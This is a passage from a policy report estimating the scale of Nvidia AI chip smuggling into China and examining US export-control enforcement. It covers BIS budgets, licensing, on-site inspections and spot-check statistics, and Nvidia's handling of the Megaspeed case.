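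If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the same prices and models as in Epoch AI's figures for Super Micro. If the servers contained only H100s and the importers declared the Chinese market price they had paid, around $50,000 a chip, the gap would represent about 64,000 H100-equivalents. So one country could account for between a tenth and a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. The comparison misses chips that travelled through Thailand or Vietnam, and any that importers also hid from Chinese customs. It is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, and it makes a total of only a few tens of thousands hard to believe unless most of the gap has an innocent explanation.

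Counting individual documents gives a far smaller number. C4ADS (2026) searched trade data for shipments that explicitly named restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 that went to Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million. It also found purchases of 56 restricted chips by universities and research institutes in Chinese government records covering about six months. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Smugglers have an obvious reason not to name restricted chips on customs forms.

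### How much of China's computing power is this?

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025. It puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, and legal imports and domestic production together at about 1.2 million, which makes the smuggled share 35 per cent. Using the low and high ends of the interval for smuggled chips, the share is 19 per cent or 57 per cent.

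ChinaTalk's breakdown gives a lower share, partly because it finds less smuggling and partly because it counts more Chinese-made chips.

| Source of capacity | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

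On these figures, smuggled chips make up 25 per cent of the hardware inside China and 16 per cent of all the hardware Chinese companies can use, including chips rented abroad. Journalists who quote "a third" and "a sixth" may therefore disagree less than they seem to. In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and rented chips together made up almost half of China's computing power. On ChinaTalk's figures, the share is 52 per cent.

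ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked out how much capacity China would need to train and run its known models. Corvino and Zakaria compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million. Their agreement supports the total but does little to establish how many chips were smuggled. Subtracting the other three sources from 2.8 million leaves about 400,000 for smuggled chips, but the remainder is over 800,000 if rented capacity is at the bottom of its range, and nothing is left if it is at the top.

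An official figure may help estimate the hardware inside China. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that refers to 16-bit operations, as such figures usually do in China, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. This is slightly below the 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's first three rows, and it would be consistent with a few hundred thousand smuggled H100-equivalents but hardly with 1.6 million. However, officials may not have counted chips that their owners prefer not to disclose.

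Counting in H100-equivalents distorts these shares somewhat. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. Smuggled chips therefore matter less for running models than their share suggests. They may matter more for training, where Chinese-made chips have not yet been shown to perform as well as their specifications. However, operators of a large cluster of smuggled chips can't get help from Nvidia's engineers when something breaks.

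Worldwide, the quantities are small. Epoch AI's median is about 3 per cent of the global stock, roughly what xAI had at the time.

### Estimates for 2026, and what would improve them

Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for 2026. Epoch AI was unsure whether smuggling would rise or fall, since prosecutors had disrupted several large operations and the United States had loosened its controls. Licensed sales have replaced less smuggling than might be expected. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had legally entered mainland China in the roughly eleven months since the United States agreed to allow them.

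New allegations have kept appearing, mostly about earlier years. Grunewald cites a report by The Information in which two anonymous sources who know a Megaspeed executive say she helped arrange shipments to China of about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion. That is one and a half times the number of chips on Epoch AI's list, and about half of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 chips through 2025. Some of these chips may already be on the list.

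Even if it's true, adding 240,000 chips to the known total and dividing by 25 per cent again would be wrong, because discovering a case also raises the detection rate. If smugglers had moved 466,000 chips and investigators now knew of 350,000, the rate would be 75 per cent. The estimated total should rise only if the new case is bigger than the undiscovered cases the estimate allowed for. A single network of 240,000 chips probably is, so it should raise the estimate, but by much less than a million.

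Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes another kind of evidence, "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips that researchers found in Chinese AI models. These can show that a developer used such chips, but not how many, and chips rented in Malaysia could leave the same traces as chips smuggled to Shenzhen. Financing documents can be more specific about location. Grunewald cites Chinese filings according to which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

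The most useful evidence would bear directly on the detection rate. Suppose investigators collected serial numbers from 200 servers on sale in China, and Nvidia and the server builders traced each to its first buyer. If 50 had come through companies already named in a case, that would suggest a detection rate of about 25 per cent. If 150 had, the rate would be nearer 75 per cent, and the estimates above would be far too high. Dealers who sell openly would be over-represented in the sample, but it would still be a better guide than a detection rate taken from tax evasion.

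Inspecting a random sample of smaller buyers in Southeast Asia would show what fraction of chips had gone missing from companies that nobody suspected. Liaw's trial may establish how many Super Micro servers reached China, which alone could change Epoch AI's alleged total by up to 70,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk wants the US government to require cloud companies to identify their Chinese customers. That would mainly narrow the estimate for rented chips, the largest and least certain of the four in its table, and make it easier to work out how many smuggled chips would be needed to account for the rest.

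## Why do licences, inspections and prosecutions miss diverted chips?

Most government checks on chip exports compare a buyer's declarations with each other. A smuggler writes all of them, so they usually agree. Inspectors and criminal investigators can find out what a buyer has hidden, but their work is slow and BIS has few people to do it.

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS polices American exports of all "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Semiconductors are one of hundreds of categories, according to *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

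Published figures for the enforcement budget differ because they count different things. Grunewald and Fist's $55 million for 2024 covers only the part that the government's accounts class as defence-related. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) puts the total at $86 million. The two resale deals described earlier would have earned $65 million to $90 million, about as much as BIS spent on enforcement that year. CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), an opinion piece, gives $122 million for 2025. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), the BIS head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave the same figure for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025.

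| Fiscal year | All of BIS | Export enforcement | Enforcement posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |

A House bill would grant the full $450 million for 2027, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, but Congress may approve less. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported that the House committee's bill for 2026 also matched the administration's request, which was $303 million. Congress eventually approved $68 million less.

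BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). A year later, Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for 65, though his count and Axios's may not cover exactly the same jobs. In its 2026 budget request, BIS said each agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. BIS analysts have also had poor tools. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, an older CSIS study, found them working mainly with Google searches and Excel. A Lawfare article proposes lending BIS about ten intelligence specialists, which would need no new law.

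Smugglers may be able to outspend BIS. Grunewald and Fist calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from just three reported cases, about 2.5 times the $55 million figure and 1.6 times BIS's full enforcement budget of $86 million. Those three cases are a small part of the trade. On the costs assumed earlier, the broker who resold $180 million of hardware for $230 million would have cleared about $8,500 a chip. At that rate, smugglers would have made about $1.2 billion on the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate for 2024, or 14 times BIS's enforcement budget.

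That ratio overstates the smugglers' advantage, because they keep most of the profit and don't pool it to evade BIS. The cost of hiding a chip relative to the cost of checking one probably matters more. A cheap replica can stand in for a $300,000 server, and if it fools the inspector, the government has paid for a visit that failed to detect the missing server.

### Licence applications and shipping papers

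A licence application names the buyer, the goods and the intended use, and officials can compare it with intelligence before anything ships. They don't get this information when nobody applies for a licence. Until November 2026, a sale to a local company in Singapore or Malaysia needed no licence in practice, so BIS had no application to review.

Licensed sales have a different weakness because BIS has little power over the chips after delivery. Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, an applicant must certify that the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote users. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, also limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the quantity sold for use in the United States. BIS can check that limit from American sales records, but compliance with the certification depends on conduct inside China. In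 *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) argue that buyers can redirect chips after import and hide the real user behind a shell company. An American laboratory must test each shipment, but the tests can only confirm what the chips are and cannot show who will use them later.

Exporters shipping goods from the United States normally file an electronic record that BIS and customs officers can search. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose picking a random sample of chips and tracing each through its licence, invoice, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipt. They rate the method's effectiveness as low on its own, because a smuggler with moderate resources can forge the documents. The trail also tends to end at the first foreign buyer. If one Malaysian company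 then sells the server to another, no American export filing records the resale.

Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever anyone exports, re-exports or changes the ownership of a controlled chip. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify distributors, require approved carriers with digital waybills, and make carriers report any consignment that doesn't arrive on time. The CSIS measures should catch chips that disappear in transit. They would have done less in the Super Micro case, because the servers allegedly reached Company-1 first and a waybill would have recorded a successful delivery.

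Even when a very large purchase is visible, it can be hard to tell where the chips went. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, but accounts of where it all went still conflict.

### What a seller has to know

A sale that needs no licence can still be illegal if the seller has "knowledge" that the goods are going to a forbidden user or place. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

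If there are warning signs, which BIS calls "red flags", the seller must inquire and resolve the doubt before going ahead. These signs include an order that doesn't suit the buyer's business, or a configuration that wouldn't work at the stated location. The seller may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the machines are for.

The weak point is how little sellers must do to verify what buyers tell them. A seller who asks for proof and receives a convincing lease for data-centre space has probably met its duty, even if the lease is false. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. The last company to sell a server usually has the best evidence of where it is going, such as a message about delivery in Shenzhen.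 That company is often the smallest in the chain and has the least to lose.

The seller's knowledge matters less when a sale does need a licence. BIS can impose a civil fine on a seller who shipped without one, even by honest mistake. To send someone to prison, prosecutors have to prove a wilful violation. Each wilful violation carries a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

### Who pays the fines

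Civil penalties have risen steeply. According to Kessler, BIS imposed $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and by July 2026 it had doubled the previous year's administrative penalties. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, paid the largest recent penalty, $252 million over shipments to China worth $126 million (Fortune, 2026). This was the legal maximum, twice the value of the shipments.

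But these cases mostly involve established businesses that misread the rules. An interview with an export lawyer, published by Kharon (2026), a firm that sells risk research, reviews BIS's penalties in early 2026, nearly all for sales to SMIC, China's leading foundry. Applied Materials had wrongly concluded that finishing its machines in South Korea took them outside American control. The Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German engineering firm, hadn't realised that moving goods between Chinese companies could need an American licence. A small California supplier had no compliance procedures at all.

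Fines of this size should make a server builder more careful about whom it supplies, but they are weak evidence that BIS can punish a broker with no assets in America. According to Roll Call (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked Congress for nearly $152 million to add 290 agents and 23 support staff, and argued that they would pay for themselves through fines. Applied Materials alone paid more than that cost. But an agency that has to justify its agents by the money they collect has a reason to pursue large, solvent companies rather than shell companies with empty bank accounts.

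### Prosecution and American reach abroad

Courts can give criminal investigators access to private messages and bank records. The Super Micro indictment, for example, quotes text messages that no licensing officer or warehouse inspector would have seen. But investigators usually get this evidence after the chips have gone.

Authorities also generally have only five years to bring an export case, and a BIS official has backed extending this to ten, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin. Complex cases can use up most of that time. BIS told Applied Materials in September 2020 that it needed a licence to supply SMIC with certain items, and the settlement came in February 2026. A company can pay a penalty after five years only if it still exists, and a trading firm set up in 2024 for a few orders will probably have vanished by then.

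American export law still applies to chips once they are abroad, and BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign reseller without a trial. An arrest is harder, since the Justice Department has to persuade another government to extradite the suspect or wait for the suspect to travel. Investigators may also need local help to read a reseller's books or enter its warehouse. BIS can act alone to cut a company off from future American goods by adding it to the Entity List. A smuggler can get around the listing by starting again under another name, though it would ruin a real data-centre operator.

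Beijing has also made the information harder to get. Exporters could once insist that Chinese distributors disclose their customers' full names, the lawyer told Kharon. China has since told its companies to ignore certain American sanctions. Some still cooperate to please their suppliers, but the lawyer expects getting the names to become more difficult.

### Paying insiders to report

Many people have to know about a large diversion, including the warehouse workers who change the labels and the accountants who pay for the freight. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to reward those who report it. Their model is the whistleblower programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of financial markets, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. The programme had awarded $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of roughly $7 billion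 to $22 billion. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a similar programme for chips.

If BIS proved that a company had illegally diverted $510 million of servers, the maximum civil fine would be $1.02 billion, and an informant could receive between $102 million and $306 million, which few smugglers could afford to match with a bribe.

The reward is 30 per cent of the fine, though, so it depends on somebody paying. An employee of an American server builder could reasonably expect the money, but an employee of a Malaysian shell company would get nothing because the fine would go unpaid. Congress could instead promise fixed sums, or a share of any chips the authorities seize. More tips would also mean more work for agents, who already have 19 leads each that they haven't turned into cases.

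Grunewald and Fist also propose letting private people sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as they already can in cases of fraud against the government. Lawyers would then do some of the investigating at their own expense, but they would look for defendants who can pay.

### Visiting the chips

An inspector who visits a data centre doesn't have to rely on the buyer's paperwork, and Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective. But an inspection works only if the inspector knows what should be there. BIS can look up how many chips a company has bought under licence or through recorded exports, but those running totals of deliveries don't show what is in the building today. The general record-keeping rules don't require chip owners to keep an inventory. Only data centres in a special programme for approved buyers must keep one and report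 twice a year.

Without a list, an inspector can still notice an obvious problem, such as a building too small for the chips its tenant has bought, but subtler discrepancies are easy to hide. The staged inspection in the Super Micro case allegedly used replica servers and a man posing as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present against names the company gave in advance, looking for tampered labels and testing whether the machines work.

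A video inspection costs less because nobody has to travel. An official can have an employee carry a camera around the building and ask for unexpected actions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Live video forgery is now a serious risk, so Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as only moderately effective.

Both kinds of visit are limited to declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency faced the same limitation in Iraq, where it concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Chip inspectors can establish that chips are missing from a declared site, but they cannot see the data centre in China where those chips are running.

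### How many spot checks are enough?

BIS doesn't need to look at every chip. Suppose a share *f* of the chips on a list is missing, and an inspector picks chips from the list at random. The chance that any one of them is where it should be is 1 − *f*. The chance that all of *n* chips are in place is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent are missing, 59 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap.

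| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 25% | 11 | 17 |

Checking 59 chips works about as well for a list of a million chips as for a list of 10,000. Even if the 59 chips were in 59 different buildings, BIS's 25 officials abroad would each have to make only two or three visits.

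The same method could also reduce the uncertainty in estimates of smuggling. Buyers outside the United States and China hold roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If all of the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled came from these buyers, about 15 per cent of the capacity sold to them would be missing. Nineteen checks would probably detect missing chips, and 400 would measure the missing share to within about 3.5 percentage points. The true share abroad is probably lower, because some smuggled chips came from American buyers, but a few hundred honest checks would still be more informative than another round of interviews with dealers.

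All this depends on a registry, a central list of which company holds which chip and where. Without one, BIS can only pick from the buyers it knows about, which takes far more checks. If ten of 1,000 buyers are fronts that bought 20 per cent of the chips and sent them all to China, an official who picks buyers at random would need to visit about 260 for a 95 per cent chance of reaching a front. An official who picks chips at random from a registry would need to check only 14 for the same chance, because the fronts bought so many.

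Replicas can also fool inspectors who check serial numbers. If a check on a missing chip exposes the gap with probability *d*, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ, where *f* is the share of chips missing. When 5 per cent are missing and replicas fool the inspector half the time, a 95 per cent chance of detection requires 119 checks instead of 59. If replicas always fool the inspector, no number of checks is enough. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest checking serial numbers first and then using attestation, in which the inspector switches the chip on and verifies a secret key stored inside it.

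### Calling chips back

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS have owners send in their chips for inspection instead of sending inspectors out. BIS would draw serial numbers at random from the registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the named chip, by an established courier, to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check the chip and return it. BIS would investigate if a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never came.

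Requests to produce a chip work mainly because they set a deadline. Shenzhen is only a few hours by air from Singapore, so a smuggler might bring back one chip in time. But the smuggler would first have to find that particular chip, perhaps in a customer's running cluster, and persuade the customer to give it up. Doing this repeatedly would be very hard, and a broker who had sold to dozens of buyers would probably fail at the first request.

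Honest owners would lose some computing time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, and a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. BIS could also lend replacements. Without them, an owner whose eight-chip H200 server stood idle for a week would lose about $5,400 in rent at late-2025 prices. Newer systems may be more awkward, because in Nvidia's large racks several accelerators share one liquid-cooled tray.

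Embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognise a swapped serial number or a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The main obstacle is that the registry does not exist. It would also have to cover re-exports, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government would help with that.

### Private auditors

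Avellar and Grunewald also want BIS to accredit private auditors to inspect data centres and review exporters' checks on their customers. No such system exists for chip exports. Audit firms can hire staff as work grows, while BIS has to wait for Congress. Local firms would also know the language and the company registers.

Auditors who depend on their clients for fees may not want to find problems. BIS could assign the auditors itself and repeat some of their inspections. Rechecking 5 per cent at random would be a serious threat to a firm that depends on its accreditation, because an auditor who had signed ten false reports would have a 40 per cent chance of exposure, and one who had signed a hundred would have a 99 per cent chance.

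Auditors can be deceived as well as bribed. Replicas like those in the Super Micro case could fool a private auditor who had a list of serial numbers but no right to switch on the machines.

### Licences for five more countries

The November 2026 rule on remote access also requires a licence to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement covers re-exports and transfers within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Unusually, the bureau's press statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

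The biggest change is that BIS can now penalise an unlicensed local sale without proving what the reseller knew. Before, a Singapore reseller that supplied a local front company had a defence if it didn't know the chips would go on to China. Now it needs a licence for the local sale itself. BIS would also learn from transfer applications who holds new chips in these countries, which is part of what a registry would need.

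Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt as long as the seller reports the transaction. The exemption covers the big American cloud companies, which own many of the chips in the region, and leaves BIS with fewer applications to review. BIS will still need staff to review the rest, but its 2027 budget request would add 370 enforcement posts and only 38 in the unit that handles licensing.

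Industry has until January 19, 2027 to comment on the rule, and the public response so far has been limited. Singapore was reviewing the rule the week it came out, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Companies and American allies protested loudly against the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, according to Morrison Foerster, and some of their complaints about cost and delay would apply to this rule too. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice. It also questions whether new licences can achieve much that better enforcement of the old rules could not. The five governments have another reason to be uneasy because BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions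 and a lower status in the export control system.

The court cases and trade data give some support to the choice of countries, at least for Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore. But smugglers can switch to other countries. Japan and India aren't on the list, yet Liaw allegedly tried to have a Japanese company place one large order, and C4ADS found shipments of restricted chips that had passed through India.

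The exemption also makes an American address more useful to a smuggler. Hao Global was in Houston and Janford Realtor in Tampa, so a similar company could present itself as an American buyer with a new data centre in Johor. The seller would have to report the sale to BIS, so inspectors would at least have a name and address to check.

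## Does having one dominant seller make the chips easier to police?

Nearly all the accelerators in known smuggling cases are Nvidia's. BIS has 25 enforcement officials abroad, while Nvidia has a commercial relationship with every server builder that uses its chips, so it could in principle do much of the policing that the government can't. But Nvidia often doesn't know who its customers sell to, and it has had reasons not to find out.

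### What Nvidia can do that BIS can't

Nvidia can refuse a buyer on suspicion alone, whereas BIS needs evidence of a violation before it can fine anyone. Nvidia can also tell every server builder to refuse the same buyer, and a builder that ignored this could lose its supply of the chips that make up about two-thirds of the market. If five designers each had a fifth of the market, a smuggler turned away by one could try the other four, and a server builder dropped by one could use another's chips.

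The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, shows what a common blacklist might achieve. Super Micro put Megaspeed on hold in about February 2025, but Nvidia didn't add it to its own no-sell list until June, according to Inquisitr. Other server builders could still supply Megaspeed during those four months. If Super Micro's hold had prompted Nvidia to do the same, the gap could have lasted days.

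Refusing a customer also costs a seller little during a shortage, because the next company in the queue will buy the chips at much the same price. Megaspeed's imports of $4.6 billion over about three years were small compared with Nvidia's revenue of $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025 alone.

Nvidia says its checks stop smugglers. When American prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to send servers to China through a Thai company, Nvidia said the would-be smugglers "failed to clear our diligence process" and got no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. This is some evidence that the checks work, but only for chips that Nvidia itself supplies. Most of its data-centre chips reach users through server builders, distributors and other intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware explains, so a buyer who fails Nvidia's checks may still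 find an intermediary willing to sell.

### What the sales records leave out

Nvidia's annual reports show that its chips can be billed in one country and shipped to another. Shipments to Singapore were under 2 per cent of revenue in the year to January 2025, so at least $21 billion of the $23.7 billion billed there was for goods sent to other countries. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, quotes the filing's explanation that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere." An outsider can't tell from these figures where the products went.

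Nvidia now counts revenue by where its customers have their headquarters, which makes chips no easier to trace. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, it warns that "the end customer and shipping location may be different." The chips in the Super Micro case would presumably have counted as sales to an American customer, because Super Micro is based in California, even though the servers allegedly went through Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China.

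Both methods are legitimate, since the figures are meant to inform investors. But Nvidia's internal records have a similar limit, so the company must ask its partners or inspect sites itself to learn who ends up with a chip.

### Counting Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, puts servers in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and rents them to customers including the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Renting chips outside China to Chinese companies was generally legal at the time. Thairath Online reports that, according to customs data from the two countries, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, more than half of them Blackwells. At $4.6 billion, the chips averaged about $34,000 each. Megaspeed reportedly bought some of its hardware through Aivres, the American arm of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Tom's Hardware reports that a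 BIS inspection of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024 raised further suspicion.

In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the American government's request and accounted for about 86,000 chips. Published descriptions of the other 50,000 differ. Grunewald writes that Nvidia couldn't find them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises Bloomberg reporting that Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed, and that this count was 50,000 too low.

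If the second description is right, the missing chips may never have been on Nvidia's list. Nvidia would then have been checking against a list that was more than a third too short, which would explain why it could tell Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. This explanation is less sinister than smuggling, but it casts more doubt on the idea that a dominant seller can police its own chips. Megaspeed was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, yet journalists with customs data would have known more about its purchases than Nvidia did.

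Crypto News Navigator reports that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, which also conflicts with the count of 86,000 chips. Fewer than 68,000 of the 136,000 imported chips were older models, so that count must include at least 18,000 Blackwells. The two figures probably come from different checks, or one of them is wrong.

Nvidia has not said how many chips it found when it visited more warehouses, but in November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on that. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

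The disagreement should be easy to settle. If Nvidia really has counted every chip, it must have a registry for this customer of the kind that BIS lacks for everyone else. BIS could pick serial numbers from it at random and ask to see those chips running. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips were gone, seven checks would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

### A sales ban and a later delivery

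Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and US authorities also say it stopped selling then, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Yet Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025. These chips are among Nvidia's most powerful, and the imports were worth about $787 million. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components, but it seems unlikely that a delivery that size fits that description.

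About an eighth of Megaspeed's recorded imports arrived five months after Nvidia had supposedly cut it off, and after a *New York Times* investigation in October had made the suspicions public. Server builders may have been delivering machines with chips they had bought before the ban, or the ban may not have applied to them. Senator Cotton's office cited the *Times* report in a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and any ties to American chip companies.

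Nvidia can reply that the government was no quicker to act. The company said in November 2025 that it had asked officials whether it had to cut off Megaspeed, and that they had said no. But Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner a year later, when Stanciuc wrote. The designation is in effect a public endorsement. Grunewald notes that the head of Aperia, one of the first companies in Southeast Asia to receive it, is also accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

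### What investigators have established

No court or agency has published a finding about the 50,000 chips. The Justice Department's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), issued on November 17, confirmed that both departments were investigating Megaspeed. Their inquiries began in 2024.

The December 8 charges against Shuwei Shao are the most direct official allegation so far. Prosecutors say he coordinated shipments to China for Megaspeed and its customers. Some of the servers allegedly went to a Megaspeed customer that appears to be Alibaba, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. The day after the charges, the company said it had never employed Shao or authorised him to act for it,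 according to ABC News' *Megaspeed distances itself from Chinese CEO accused in scheme* (2026).

These allegations may have little to do with the 50,000 chips. Prosecutors say Shao placed his orders through other companies to hide Megaspeed's involvement, so those servers probably wouldn't appear in customs records under Megaspeed's name. The charges could be true even if all 136,000 recorded imports are where Nvidia says they are.

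### From "no evidence" to "sources of leakages"

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and said buyers monitored themselves carefully. Prosecutors now allege that servers worth at least $510 million had reached China in the few weeks before he spoke. A smuggler with a freight company could move a full rack without much difficulty, and most of the smuggled chips reported by then were in smaller servers.

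On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", and described a vast supply chain with "sources of leakages." In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. He also said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

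Huang's statement is a denial about what Nvidia believed. It could be sincere and still not settle the legal question, because the export rules also treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge.

Fifteen national security and AI policy specialists had raised that question in a letter to the attorney general, Todd Blanche, on November 17. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the letter, and the signatories included a former inspector general of the CIA. According to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), they asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of diversion, or had "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations." The letter has no legal force. Blanche has since said the department has no evidence that Huang broke the law, but that does not rule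 out violations by others at the company. Nvidia has delayed its latest quarterly report while it examines possible export violations and reviews its disclosures.

### The new compliance posts

On the day of the letter, Nvidia announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three directors, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson. The committee will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. The company has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its chief security officer will report directly to Huang. It has also introduced tracking software called Fleet Intelligence.

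The most useful change may be that Nvidia's trade compliance and national security teams now report to the committee as well as to Jensen Huang, the chief executive. Huang has admitted to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and employees who might hesitate to reject a customer with a personal tie to their boss can now take their concerns to the committee. But the announcement doesn't mention any power to block a sale, and the committee meets four times a year, so it can't review many orders.

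### Reasons not to look

Nvidia's interest in the export rules probably weakens its incentive to police its chips more than the profit on any one suspicious order does. It spent 2025 lobbying to sell more chips to China. Confirming large-scale smuggling would have strengthened the case for tighter controls across Southeast Asia, where it was also selling. Nvidia also needs Beijing's goodwill, so it has reason to avoid appearing to work for American law enforcement. Its top lawyer told Congress that the company had agreed to "non-public" conditions with Chinese regulators to win approval for a key deal, according to PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026).

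The law also gives Nvidia a reason not to audit its customers. If an audit finds chips missing, Nvidia has to stop selling to that customer until it resolves the doubt, and prosecutors can later use the audit to show what Nvidia knew. A seller that never audits avoids both problems unless prosecutors can prove that it deliberately avoided finding out.

Punishing Nvidia is hard as well. Suppose BIS proved that Nvidia was responsible for illegally diverting 50,000 chips at $34,000 each. The chips would be worth $1.7 billion, and the maximum civil fine would be twice that, $3.4 billion, or 2.6 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. BIS could hurt the company far more by barring it from exporting, but this would also cut off America's allies and the overseas data centres of American cloud companies.

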